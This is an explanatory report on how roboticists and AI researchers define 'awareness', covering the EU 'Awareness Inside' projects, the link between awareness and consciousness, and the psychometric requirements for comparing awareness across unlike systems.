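# Defining awareness for engineering: undefined use, prototypes, definitions and what each allows us to measure

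## What engineers call awareness, and why they disagree

In robotics and artificial intelligence, awareness means a machine's capacity to take in information about its surroundings, itself or other agents, and to act on it. Engineers apply the word to drones, cars, chatbots, groups of robots and office buildings, but they have not agreed on a definition. Some use it to mean little more than sensing, while others mean something close to human consciousness. This matters in practice because a funder or buyer who hears that two machines are aware may want to know which is more aware, and nobody can answer that unless the word means the same thing for both.

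### The dictionary sense

The everyday meaning of awareness is easy to satisfy. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Cambridge English Dictionary, which defines awareness as "knowledge that something exists", or a present understanding of a situation or subject based on information or experience. The paper's first example is a drone that uses simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) to build a map of its surroundings while working out its own position on that map.

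Suppose the drone flies into a storeroom with a pillar in the middle. Its sensors measure distances, some of which fit a single object that stays put while the drone moves, and the software adds an obstacle there on the map. The drone now holds current information, from its own sensors, that the pillar exists. It therefore meets the definition, unless one insists that only a living thing can know anything.

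A robot arm that detects contact with its environment and a social robot that learns how its environment is organised also count as aware in the dictionary sense. Della Santina and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, awareness is already widespread in robotics. But they add that the broad definition leaves engineers without a common framework for discussing levels of awareness across domains, and that the word seems to imply more than the definition covers, partly because people associate it with consciousness.

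Each discipline has added its own meaning of awareness, and *Awareness in Robots* (Şişman and Djedilbaev, 2025) lists several. Clinicians connect awareness with responsiveness. Researchers on metacognition connect it with the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and neurobiologists use the word for human consciousness as the brain and body produce it. Roboticists, in the paper's account, mean that a non-biological system can perceive its environment or itself and respond to what it perceives.

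In an older engineering use, the users are aware rather than the software, which only helps them to be. *FUNCTIONAL VERSUS CONSCIOUS AWARENESS IN CSCW-SYSTEMS*, by Totter, Gross and Stary, dates from the late 1990s and is about groupware, the software that lets people work together at a distance. In groupware, "awareness information" shows users who else is present, what they are doing and whether they are available.

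### The 2021 call for "awareness inside"

In June 2021 the European Innovation Council, a European Union body that funds new technology, brought these meanings together in a call for research proposals titled "Awareness Inside". *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, the text of the call, acknowledges that progress has been difficult because it is hard to agree on what it means to be aware. It adds that most researchers would nevertheless agree that "we do not have any truly aware artificial system yet", and that awareness is much more than sophisticated sensing.

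The mapping drone does not count as aware by that remark, but the call contains no test that would show why. The word "truly" distinguishes the drone from a machine that nobody has built, and the applicants had to work out what the difference was.

The Council partly blamed philosophy and science. Most accounts of awareness start from an individual human subject, which in the Council's view hinders treating awareness as a measurable feature of any sufficiently complex system. Every proposal therefore had to offer a new concept of awareness that applies to systems other than humans and has implications for how to recognise or measure it. Applicants also had to demonstrate what awareness adds to a technology, for instance in performance, flexibility, reliability or the user's experience. Finally, they had to set out an approach to "awareness engineering" that covered its tools, limits, and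 ethical and regulatory requirements.

Trust was another motive. The Council cited the argument that people will not accept robots, chatbots or decision-support systems as partners unless they can ascribe some awareness and understanding to them. This motive is in slight tension with the wish to measure awareness, because a machine can earn trust by seeming aware, whether or not it has whatever property the measurements are meant to detect.

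The European Innovation Council's *Awareness inside* page describes a portfolio of eight funded projects that share a budget of €27 million. According to the page, the projects began in October 2022 and run for up to 60 months. Their stated mission is to enrich AI systems with functions associated with "consciousness/awareness", and the slash leaves it unclear whether the Council means one thing or two.

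### Eight projects, eight accounts

The table below follows the 2024 paper by Della Santina and colleagues. Researchers from all eight projects wrote it, with a section for each project's own view. For METATOOL and VALAWAI, the table also draws on two papers that members of those projects presented at a 2024 conference in Rome: *Towards a Theory of Awareness* (Sanz, Rodríguez and colleagues) and *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI* (Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues).

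| Project | What its researchers are building | What they mean by awareness | How they relate it to consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYMBIOTIK | Data displays that adapt to the user during critical decisions | A latent property of a properly organised system, with a strong social side | They discuss the problem of subjective experience but state no relation |
| ASTOUND | A chatbot with an internal model of attention | The quality that lets a system hold a coherent, contextual conversation and regulate itself | They use the two terms mostly interchangeably |
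| SymAware | Software for drones and self-driving vehicles that share space with people | Situational awareness: a grasp of current state, others' intentions, uncertainty and risk | Not stated |
| CAVAA | A cognitive architecture for robots and artificial agents | The acuity of experience of a "conscious scene" made from perception, memory and inference about hidden things | They define awareness by way of consciousness |
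| EMERGE | Robot swarms, modular soft robots and collaborating robot arms | Collaborative awareness, which emerges when many simple agents combine their local states | Della Santina and colleagues describe the position as direct opposition |
| METATOOL | Robots that use and invent tools | Real-time understanding of sensory flows, with a focus on monitoring one's own uncertainty | Sanz and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms |
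| SUST(AI)N | Smart buildings with intelligence spread over many devices | A distributed system's capability to reach "C2 consciousness" by reasoning over its own models, data and settings | They define awareness as a level of consciousness |
| VALAWAI | AI that takes human values into account | Building representations of a situation, and using them to deliberate and to explain decisions | Abbo and colleagues call machine awareness a subset of consciousness |

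The term "C2" in the SUST(AI)N row comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his co-authors, who in 2017 separated two levels of consciousness. As Abbo and colleagues explain them, one level is global availability, in which information becomes available to the rest of the system for further processing and report. The other, C2, is self-monitoring, which includes confidence, reflection and knowledge of one's own memory. Either can exist without the other. A building that checks its own sensors and repairs its own settings is therefore a candidate for awareness in the SUST(AI)N sense, though most people would hesitate to call it conscious.

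The same mapping drone fares differently under each row's definition. Many SLAM systems continuously estimate the uncertainty in their own position, so a drone that acts on that estimate partly meets METATOOL's definition. It falls short of SymAware's because it models obstacles but doesn't infer anyone's intentions. To meet VALAWAI's, it would need to explain decisions such as turning left at a pillar. EMERGE's collaborative awareness hardly applies to a drone flying alone.

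Researchers on the same project also sometimes define awareness differently. Şişman and Djedilbaev were also funded by METATOOL, and their "synthetic awareness" is a robot's ability to predict the outcomes of its actions. This is related to monitoring uncertainty but differs from it, because a robot could predict well without being able to judge how far to rely on its predictions. VALAWAI's entry in the joint paper ties awareness to representation and explanation. Luc Steels, who wrote the VALAWAI proposal, described awareness differently in an interview, DeepSync's *CONSCIOUS MACHINES?*: "When you wake up, you're aware. When you sleep, you're not." This describes being awake, and a system could pass or fail by that standard without explaining any of its decisions.

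The definitions vary partly because the Council asked for multiple new concepts of awareness, and partly because applications have different needs. A car needs to predict what a pedestrian will do next, while a robot that invents tools needs to detect when its own plan is unreliable. Abbo and colleagues argue that trying to unify the definitions would be "counterproductive and limiting" because it would lose the detail that each field needs. At the same conference, Sanz and colleagues called for a single theory that applies to both humans and machines. Much of this disagreement comes from an older dispute about consciousness.

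### Awareness and consciousness

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block separated two things that people call consciousness. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) summarises the first, phenomenal consciousness, as the subjective feeling of being in a particular state. The second, access consciousness, is the availability of a state's content for reasoning or for guiding speech and action. A person with toothache normally has both, because she feels the pain and can also report it, chew on the other side and ring the dentist.

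Engineers can examine a machine's access to information and set aside whether it feels anything. The drone's route planner has access to the pillar's position and uses it to steer, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code or moving the pillar. Neither check would show whether it feels like anything to be the drone.

Şişman and Djedilbaev find that some of the literature treats awareness and consciousness as distinct, and some treats them as the same phenomenon. They also note that some authors define each term by the other, which is circular, and that roboticists often include neither in their models. CAVAA's researchers avoid the circularity by explaining consciousness separately, as the coherent experience that results when a brain integrates many subconscious processes. But their account makes awareness depend on consciousness, so anyone who wanted to show that a robot was aware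 in CAVAA's sense would first have to show that it had a conscious scene.

Researchers who treat "awareness" and "consciousness" as synonyms do so for different reasons. ASTOUND's researchers work from attention schema theory, according to which subjective awareness results from building an internal model of one's own attention. If the theory is right, a machine with such a model is subjectively aware, and "consciousness" doesn't name anything further. Sanz and colleagues are more cautious. They follow the biologist Francis Crick, who found the difference between the terms hard to pin down and used them as synonyms. But they also observe that "awareness" is usually associated with information and "consciousness" with sentience, and they limit their own work to information, so they study something close to Block's access consciousness.

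Their policy is supported by an assumption about mechanisms. Crick and his colleague Christof Koch tentatively assumed that aspects of consciousness as different as pain and visual awareness share one basic mechanism, or a few. If they are right, an engineer who understood one kind of awareness would understand most of what explains the others, and fine distinctions of vocabulary could wait. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman rejected the idea in 1994. He wrote that it is not worth asking how to define or explain consciousness "because there's no one thing for which all the answers would be the same". In his view, there are only many sub-capabilities, such as kinds of perception, learning and self-monitoring, each with its own explanation. Sanz and colleagues quote both views and reply that a single mechanism "need not be an impossible dream". That hope is reasonable, but they do not yet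 have the mechanism, and the variety of the eight projects fits Sloman's view at least as well as theirs.

Some researchers take a middle position and treat awareness as one part of consciousness. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, borrow this idea from medicine, where clinicians distinguish how awake a patient is from what the patient is aware of. (Steels's remark about waking and sleeping concerns wakefulness.) Evers and colleagues set two minimal conditions for aware processing, the capacity to select relevant information and to use it intentionally to reach goals. Abbo and colleagues also call awareness a subset of consciousness, but they hold that only humans are conscious, so on their view a machine can be aware but never conscious.

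Meertens and colleagues want to separate "awareness" from "consciousness", at least for machines. All three also co-wrote a paper on EMERGE, the project furthest from consciousness in the table. Part of their argument concerns measurement, because people tend to treat consciousness as either present or absent, whereas it sounds natural to call one system more aware than another. They are also concerned with how the public sees machines. They cite a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which about a third of participants denied that a large language model could have any experience at all, but people who used such systems more were readier to attribute experience to them. Such attributions can affect how far people trust a machine and what they think they owe it, so Meertens and colleagues would rather evaluate machines using a word that doesn't encourage them.

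The word probably can't do this on its own. The Steels interview is about awareness, but its headline is a question about conscious machines. However, engineers can build on a long-standing technical use. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley described situation awareness as perceiving the relevant features of an environment, interpreting what they mean and anticipating how they may change. Aviation specialists apply the idea to whole teams, and nobody takes them to mean that a flight crew is conscious as a group.

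Meertens and colleagues rejected the term "access consciousness", partly because it would bring in disputes about consciousness and animal minds. They also objected that access requires a subject to whom the information is available. A swarm of robots may have no such subject. Its information is spread over many small machines, yet the swarm as a whole still gets the work done.

Experimental psychology offers some support for separating awareness from consciousness, though less than it first appears to. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) cites studies of vision and implicit learning, which suggest that people can be aware of information without being explicitly conscious of it. A writer who uses the two words as synonyms can accept the same results but describe them as cases in which the brain processes information without awareness. The experiments show that information can guide a person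 who cannot report it, but not whether to call this awareness.

### Five systems to think with

From here on, five machines from the literature above serve as examples to make the argument easier to follow.

- The mapping drone builds a map of its surroundings and locates itself on it. Della Santina and colleagues use it to show how little the dictionary asks.
- The warehouse swarm is a group of robots that handle boxes together. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers varied how much the robots knew about where the boxes were and about their own faults. No single robot need have the whole picture, so one has to ask whether awareness belongs to the robots or to the group.
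- The hospital check-in kiosk comes from Abbo and colleagues, who imagine it in a busy city hospital, among noise and patients of every age and culture. Present kiosks hurry people through a form. An aware one would respond to a patient's emotions, and for that, the authors say, it is not enough to detect a smile: the machine has to establish common ground and form some idea of what the other person thinks.
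- The image classifier is a neural network for medical diagnosis. It takes in a scan and returns a label, and it has no body and does not move. Meertens and colleagues set it beside a swarm of firefighting drones and remark that both might reasonably count as aware, although it is unclear how to compare them.
- The thermostat senses temperature and switches the heating. It holds current information about the room and acts on it, so on a generous reading it meets the dictionary definition too. For Meertens and colleagues it is not aware, because it cannot adapt its response, cope with new conditions or combine temperature with information from other sources.

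### Three ways to proceed

An engineer who wants to work on awareness can proceed in three ways. The pragmatic approach is to use the word in research and design without first defining it. The prototype approach is to choose a model case of an aware robot, real or imagined, and count other systems as aware to the degree that they resemble it. The definitional approach is to state in advance what a system must have or do to count as aware.

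These labels sort arguments, not schools of thought. Della Santina and colleagues arrange their survey by project. The organisers of ICAART's *Special Session on AI with Awareness Inside*, where Sanz and Abbo presented their papers in Rome, did not divide the field this way either. They invited work on architectures, applications and measures for awareness, among other topics.

Authors can also switch between approaches within a few pages. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) opens by using "awareness" in a way its authors admit is lax. They then define "experiential awareness" as an entity's ability to identify a here and now, with a clear distinction between past and present. In their review of related work, they go back to using the word in whatever sense each cited author intended.

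Other writers use the word "pragmatic" differently from this report. In *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, the pragmatists are people who would call a machine conscious if it behaved much like a person. Meertens and colleagues call their programme "a pragmatic lens", but they define awareness on their second page, so this report classes their approach as definitional.

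## What comparing awareness across systems requires

An engineer needs more than a number for each machine to say that one is more aware than another. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about testing language models, gives the example of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a value, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. An awareness test could likewise produce a score that means nothing for the machine being tested.

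Psychologists have long faced this difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which they cannot see either. Their work, together with more recent comparisons of people and machines, suggests four requirements for comparing two systems:

1. Same attribute: both scores concern the same thing.
2. Stated rule: a rule that others can read links the attribute to observations.
3. Agreed order: the scores have at least an order, so people agree on which of two scores is higher.
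4. Fair test: the test favours neither kind of system.

### The same attribute

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so engineers have to infer it from what a machine does. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "construct" for attributes of people, such as anxiety, that also have to be inferred. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks can check later whether the high scorers do good work, and doesn't need to know what the test measures. A psychologist who says a test measures anxiety has no single outcome to check against, so she must rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. The test has construct validity to the extent that this evidence supports her interpretation.

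Cronbach and Meehl describe a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition instead. The tester then needs further findings, for instance that the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness and are almost unrelated to career aims.

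A test for warehouse robots might produce scores that predict how rarely a robot drops a box. That is enough for a buyer who wants fewer dropped boxes. A manufacturer who calls the score a measure of awareness should also show that high-scoring robots cope better when someone moves a shelf, and that the score doesn't just reflect grip strength.

A construct gets its meaning from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. People who assume different networks cannot rely on the same validation of a test. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The eight European projects have the same problem. METATOOL's researchers might accept a test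 of whether a robot knows when it is uncertain, while SymAware's could object that the test leaves out other agents' intentions. If each group scored its own robot on its own test, scores of 7 and 5 would not show which robot was more aware.

Two systems don't need to take the same test to be compared. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas at room temperature in entirely different ways, and can compare the results because their theory ties both to one quantity. A similar theory might let us compare a swarm with an image classifier, but awareness researchers have none as strong. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychologists work with vague, half-finished theoretical networks, and that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is" while the research goes on. They still required a tester to describe the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

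### A stated rule

An operationalisation is a rule that links a construct to something observable. For example, a laboratory might say that a robot detects a fault in one of its joints if it takes weight off that joint within ten seconds, and that its score is the percentage of faults it detects. Another laboratory could apply this rule to its own robot or explain what is wrong with it. The European Innovation Council's phrase "truly aware" comes with no such rule, so other laboratories have nothing to apply or criticise. Cronbach and Meehl require a tester to show "explicit, public steps of inference" between the construct and the observations.

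A clear rule can still fail to measure the intended construct. For example, an experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate, which anyone can check. But if hunger is a need of the body's tissues, this definition leaves out how much energy the animal has used. Similarly, a robot that shifted its weight every ten seconds on a timer would score 100% on the joint rule without detecting anything.

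Cronbach and Meehl therefore held that one validates "a principle for making inferences" rather than the test itself. The same robot's results might justify inferring that it detects loose joints but not that it is aware of itself.

The rule also has to specify how to combine results. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a benchmark for language models, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average therefore favours models that are good at law, although there is no prior reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence. Similarly, an awareness test with nine navigation tasks and one conversation would favour the mapping drone over the hospital kiosk, even if the testers scored every task correctly.

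### An agreed order

In the 1930s a British committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members never agreed. Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that they disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and distinguished four types of scale by what we can learn from the numerals. The last column of the table applies his types to awareness.

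| Scale | What the numbers show | An example from Stevens | What an engineer could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things belong to the same class | Numbers on football players | These robots are aware in different ways |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | This robot is more aware than that one |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Temperature in centigrade | The upgrade improved both robots' awareness by the same amount |
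| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Length | This robot is twice as aware as that one |

Each scale also permits the claims in the rows above it. A funder who asks which of two machines is more aware needs an ordinal scale. Saying that one is twice as aware as the other requires a ratio scale, which has a zero point where a machine has no awareness. Researchers disagree about where that point lies, since a thermostat is aware by the dictionary definition but not by Meertens and colleagues' definition.

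When awareness is graded on an ordinal scale, which system has the higher average can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose a tester grades a robot's response to a fault from 1 to 4: it notices nothing, notices the fault, locates it, or explains its cause. In two trials, a red robot gets a 1 and a 4, and a blue robot gets a 2 both times. The red robot has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. But only the order of the grades has meaning, so the tester could equally have numbered them 1, 5, 6 and 7. The red robot would then average 4 and the blue one 5, even though both robots had done the same things.

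Stevens did not want to forbid such averages, because psychologists often got useful results from them. But he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), criticised using his scale types to guide the design of statistical software. One can accept their criticism and still want a ranking of robots that doesn't reverse when somebody renumbers the grades.

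If the drone is better at locating objects and the kiosk is better at reading people, neither is more aware overall until someone decides how much each ability counts. An alternative to weighting the abilities is to keep their ratings separate in an awareness profile.

### A test that favours neither kind of system

Suppose two robots, A and B, can detect faults in their own joints. A tester loosens a joint on each robot in 100 trials, and each robot detects the fault in 80 of them. To pass a trial, a robot must also report the fault aloud clearly enough for the tester to understand. The tester understands all 80 of A's reports but only 50 of B's, because B's speaker is poor. A therefore scores 80% and B scores 50%, although they detect faults equally well.

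Psychologists would say that the test lacks measurement invariance. The condition for invariance is

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

where X is the test result, θ (theta) is the ability and g is the kind of system. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a result for a system with a certain ability and of a certain kind, and the right side is the probability for a system with that ability, whatever its kind. When the two are equal, knowing the kind of system adds nothing to a prediction of the result once the ability is known. Here θ is 0.8 for both robots, but the probability of a pass is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so the condition fails.

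Invariance does not require equal scores. If robot B had detected only 50 faults and reported them all clearly, its lower score would have been fair. Statisticians call a real difference between groups "impact", and use "differential item functioning" for a difference in results between equally able people from different groups (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*).

The tester cannot tell these cases apart from the scores alone. A robot that detects 80 of 100 faults but loses 30 of the reports has a pass rate of 50%, and so does one that detects 60 and loses 10. To distinguish them, the tester needs an anchor, a task already known to be fair to both robots. Recording whether each robot takes weight off the loose joint might work, unless B also has legs that make it slow to shift its weight.

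A bad anchor can make the comparison worse. Wallin and Huang give an example of a five-question test in which three questions are fair. The other two are easier for one group than for equally able people in a comparison group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on a logarithmic scale of the odds of success. If the tester wrongly chooses the question with the 0.8 advantage as the anchor, the calculation treats that advantage as extra ability. The group then appears 0.8 more able than it is, and the three fair questions appear biased against it by the same amount, but these wrong estimates fit the responses exactly as well as the correct ones.

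Wallin and Huang also describe a method that needs no anchor, which is to choose the account with the least total bias. It gives the right answer in their example because most of the questions are fair. But a set of tasks written for walking robots might disadvantage drones on nearly every task, and the method would then underestimate the drones' ability instead of detecting the bias.

Invariance also comes in degrees. Sühr and colleagues write a person's score on a question as X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the trait (the θ above), λ is how much the score rises per unit of ξ, α is a starting level and ε is random error. Metric invariance requires the same λ in both groups. Robot B's voice violates this requirement, because each additional fault detected adds one pass to A's total but an average of only five-eighths of a pass to B's. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025)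 compares this kind of problem to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometres.

Scalar invariance requires the same α as well, and researchers need at least partial scalar invariance to compare the average trait levels of two groups. Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve even among people. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) tested a questionnaire for people who do paid tasks online and found full metric invariance across countries and income groups, but could not establish full scalar invariance. Robots and chatbots differ from each other far more than these workers do.

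A failure of invariance can also mean that the two groups do not share the attribute. Sühr and colleagues discuss studies that give language models personality questionnaires written for people and find human-like averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages often fall near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question can also average near the middle, because some questions are worded in reverse. The matching averages are therefore poor evidence of a shared trait.

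*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that psychologists define invariance only over a population that has the trait. A tester who gives the questionnaire to a model therefore assumes that the model has a personality. Likewise, showing that an awareness test is fair to two machines requires assuming that both have the attribute it measures.

### Competence and performance

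Robot B can do more than its score shows. Cognitive scientists call this a gap between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what a system does when tested). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should take this gap as seriously for machines as they do for infants and animals.

Babies' clumsy hands can hide what they know about gravity. They drop their favourite toys, but psychologists found that they stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall. A fairer test, one that doesn't depend on a physical ability the subject lacks, can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some words and short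 phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines similarly fair:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image classifier call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made the classifiers view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them made the cat look like a dog to people too.
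- Give people a machine's limits. Some classifiers label patches of visual noise as crossword puzzles or bagels, and they have no option to say "noise". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. Human accuracy drops suddenly when a cropped image becomes too small, and machines at first seemed not to share this pattern. They did show it when researchers used crops chosen for machines instead of crops chosen for people.

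Some differences between people and machines remain after all three adjustments. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Firestone argues that none of the adjustments explains this result, so it probably reflects a real difference between people and those networks.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a case similar to robot B's. To test whether a language model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better, or compare the probabilities it gives to each. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering the question places an extra demand on the model, as speaking aloud does on robot B.

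Good performance can also overstate a system's ability. A robot that announced a fault on every trial would pass all 100 unless some trials had no fault. Millière and Rathkopf therefore treat both successes and failures as evidence, which later findings can overturn.

Whether a demand is extra depends on how awareness is defined. If awareness means detecting faults, the spoken report is irrelevant and the tester should remove it. VALAWAI's definition of awareness, however, includes explaining one's decisions. Under that definition, the tester could let robot B print its report instead of speaking it, but could not drop the report. Nobody can judge whether the 50% score is unfair to robot B until it is clear what the test is supposed to measure.

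### Versions of one system and unlike systems

The four requirements are easiest to meet when an engineer compares versions of one system. In the warehouse experiment that Meertens and colleagues describe, the robots knew either which quarter of the area a box was in or its exact location, and could either only detect a fault or also diagnose it. The task and the measure of efficiency stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to what they had changed. The swarm with the most information about both boxes and faults was not the most efficient.

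The experimenters assumed that the swarm was aware and asked how this affected its work, so they could rank the versions by efficiency without settling what awareness is. Even between versions of the same system, a test can be unfair. A new version of robot B with a better speaker would do better on the spoken test without detecting any more faults.

Systems with similar architectures are nearly as easy to compare, because they tend to face similar constraints and the tasks need only small adjustments. Comparing dissimilar systems requires much more. To compare the swarm with the image classifier, Meertens and colleagues would assess the same abilities in both, using several tasks for each ability and the same performance measures, and adapt the tasks to each system. They call such comparisons "inherently more speculative".

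Giving both systems the same task may be unfair, since the classifier cannot carry boxes, but different tasks may not measure the same ability on the same scale. If the swarm and the classifier each succeed on 80% of their own trials, the classifier's trials may have been easier. Animal psychologists have adapted tasks for many species, such as pulling a string to get food, and Meertens and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still dispute whether these tasks measure the same ability in each species. Anyone comparing unlike machines therefore has to show that the adapted tasks are equivalent, which the warehouse researchers could take for granted.

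Comparisons between machines and living things are harder still, because the two differ in what they are made of and how they came about, and because comparing them revives disputes about consciousness. Testers can also score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises. For example, a tester who expects robot B to report every loose joint should first find out how often people notice a sprained ankle straight away.

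## Leaving the term undefined and using it

Engineers can build a robot, call it aware and test it without defining awareness. The case for this pragmatic approach is that an early definition may draw the subject's boundary in the wrong place, that sciences have often defined their main terms late, and that researchers can make progress on one part of a subject before they settle the whole.

### Reasons to postpone a definition

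The worry about early definitions comes from neuroscience. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) proposed looking for the brain activity behind consciousness, which they also called awareness, but chose not to define it precisely. They thought everyone has a rough idea of what the word means, and that a precise definition would probably be misleading or too restrictive until scientists understood the problem much better.

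They wanted to use evidence from animals, so they assumed that higher mammals have some essential features of consciousness and that language is not one of them. If they had begun by defining consciousness as the ability to describe one's experience in words, monkeys would not have qualified and experiments on them would have looked irrelevant. Roboticists run a similar risk. If awareness means one machine's grasp of its surroundings, the warehouse swarm is unaware by definition, since no single robot needs information about the whole warehouse, and nobody has a reason to test what the swarm can do.

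Crick and Koch postponed a full definition of consciousness, but they ruled out some definitions by deciding that it does not require language. They also set aside self-consciousness, the question of what consciousness is for, and whether an octopus or a worm is conscious. By making these decisions, they still told other scientists which experiments would be relevant.

Crick and Koch argued that sciences define their terms late. In an article excerpted by The Information Philosopher, they invite anyone who finds their policy of leaving the term undefined evasive to try defining "gene". Biologists traced genes through generations of fruit flies for decades before they knew what genes were made of. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) uses electromagnetism as an example. Physicists learned what there was to explain as they developed new theories and instruments,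 rather than first working out what electromagnetic phenomena were and then looking for a theory to explain them.

These examples show that a science can succeed without an early definition, but they all come from successful sciences. A fair test of the premise would also count the research programmes that postponed a definition and failed.

The third premise is about where to start, and Crick and Koch chose vision because the visual system is fairly similar in people and other primates, researchers had already done many experiments on it, and it seemed easier to study than self-awareness. They called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". Starting with vision let them ask which neurons are active when a person is aware of seeing something, and what is special about how those neurons connect and fire. They suggested that neurons responding to the same object fire in rhythm, probably 40 to 70 times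 a second, which other scientists could test without a definition of consciousness.

Crick and Koch could also learn from cases in which awareness is missing. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can point fairly accurately at objects they say they cannot see, a condition known as blindsight. Crick and Koch wanted to find out which brain pathways make this possible, because a comparison with ordinary sight might show which pathways awareness needs. The comparison relies on people who can say whether they see the object. Engineers cannot make an equivalent comparison between robots, because they do not agree on which robots are clearly aware and which clearly are not.

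Crick and Koch relied on their assumption of a shared mechanism to generalize from vision to other kinds of awareness. Without that assumption, a complete account of how people see a cat might reveal nothing about how they feel pain, let alone how a robot notices a loose joint.

### Sloman's case against the word

Sloman rejects that assumption. In 1994 he remarked that there is no one thing to define, and his 2010 paper argues this at greater length. Most people agree that a sleeper is unconscious, but many of them also agree that you must be conscious to be frightened by a lion in a nightmare. Similarly, sleepwalkers are asleep, but one who gets dressed and walks downstairs must have seen the clothes and the stairs, and anyone who sees things must be conscious. Sloman concludes that people have a family of different notions of consciousness, all so flawed that no common label is fit for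 stating an engineering goal, because nobody could tell whether the engineers had achieved it.

Sloman agrees with Crick and Koch that researchers should not start by defining consciousness, but his reason also counts against using the word. Crick and Koch expected a definition to come once scientists understood more, whereas Sloman expects scientists to stop thinking that there is one important phenomenon to explain. He advises them to replace questions about "it" with many questions about particular capabilities in animals and machines of different designs.

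Sloman's treatment of introspection is an example. If a program introspected whenever it used information about its own state, such as when it checks whether two stored values are equal, almost every program would be self-conscious, which is not what designers mean. Sloman objects that such a simple program discards the information once it has made its choice, and that the information concerns only tiny details. He would reserve non-trivial introspection for a system that observes itself while it does other work, describes its own state at a high level (for instance, that it is making no progress on a problem), and keeps the description for later use. The mapping drone fails this test if it only corrects its position from moment to moment. It would come closer if it recorded that it keeps getting lost near shiny floors and used that record to plan its next route.

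This is more useful to an engineer than the word "introspection" alone, but Sloman has reached it by saying what he means. In *What Does A Sloman Want?*, a reply to the paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2009) notices a similar tension. He agrees that the concept of consciousness is confused and that little productive work can be done yet on building conscious machines. Sloman also says that progress requires better concepts for describing designs, but McDermott thinks that trying to clear up the terminology before designing intelligent agents would be "a complete waste of time". He expects researchers to blunder around for quite a while before they know which concepts matter.

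McDermott also asks how researchers who disagree about what consciousness is can be sure that they are *not* working on it. The pragmatic approach has a similar problem, because engineers who leave awareness undefined cannot be sure that they are working on it.

### One trait at a time

Many roboticists have proceeded in roughly the way McDermott recommends. As Sanz and colleagues describe the usual practice, researchers select one or more characteristics that people associate with human consciousness and then develop a machine that demonstrates them. Their examples include:

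- anticipation and imagination (Aleksander)
- mirror self-recognition (Tani)
- inner speech, the silent talk with which people comment on what they are doing (Chella)
- proprioceptive self-awareness, or a sense of the position of one's own body (Hoffmann)
- metacognitive self-awareness, or awareness of one's own thinking (Hernández)
- qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red (Haikonen).

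A designer could give a hospital kiosk inner speech by having it put its situation into words, such as "the patient has not answered and the room is noisy", and use that sentence as an input when choosing its next action. If the kiosk repeats its question more loudly, anyone can check whether the sentence made a difference by removing it and running the trial again. The designer doesn't need a theory of awareness to do any of this, or even an opinion about whether the kiosk is aware.

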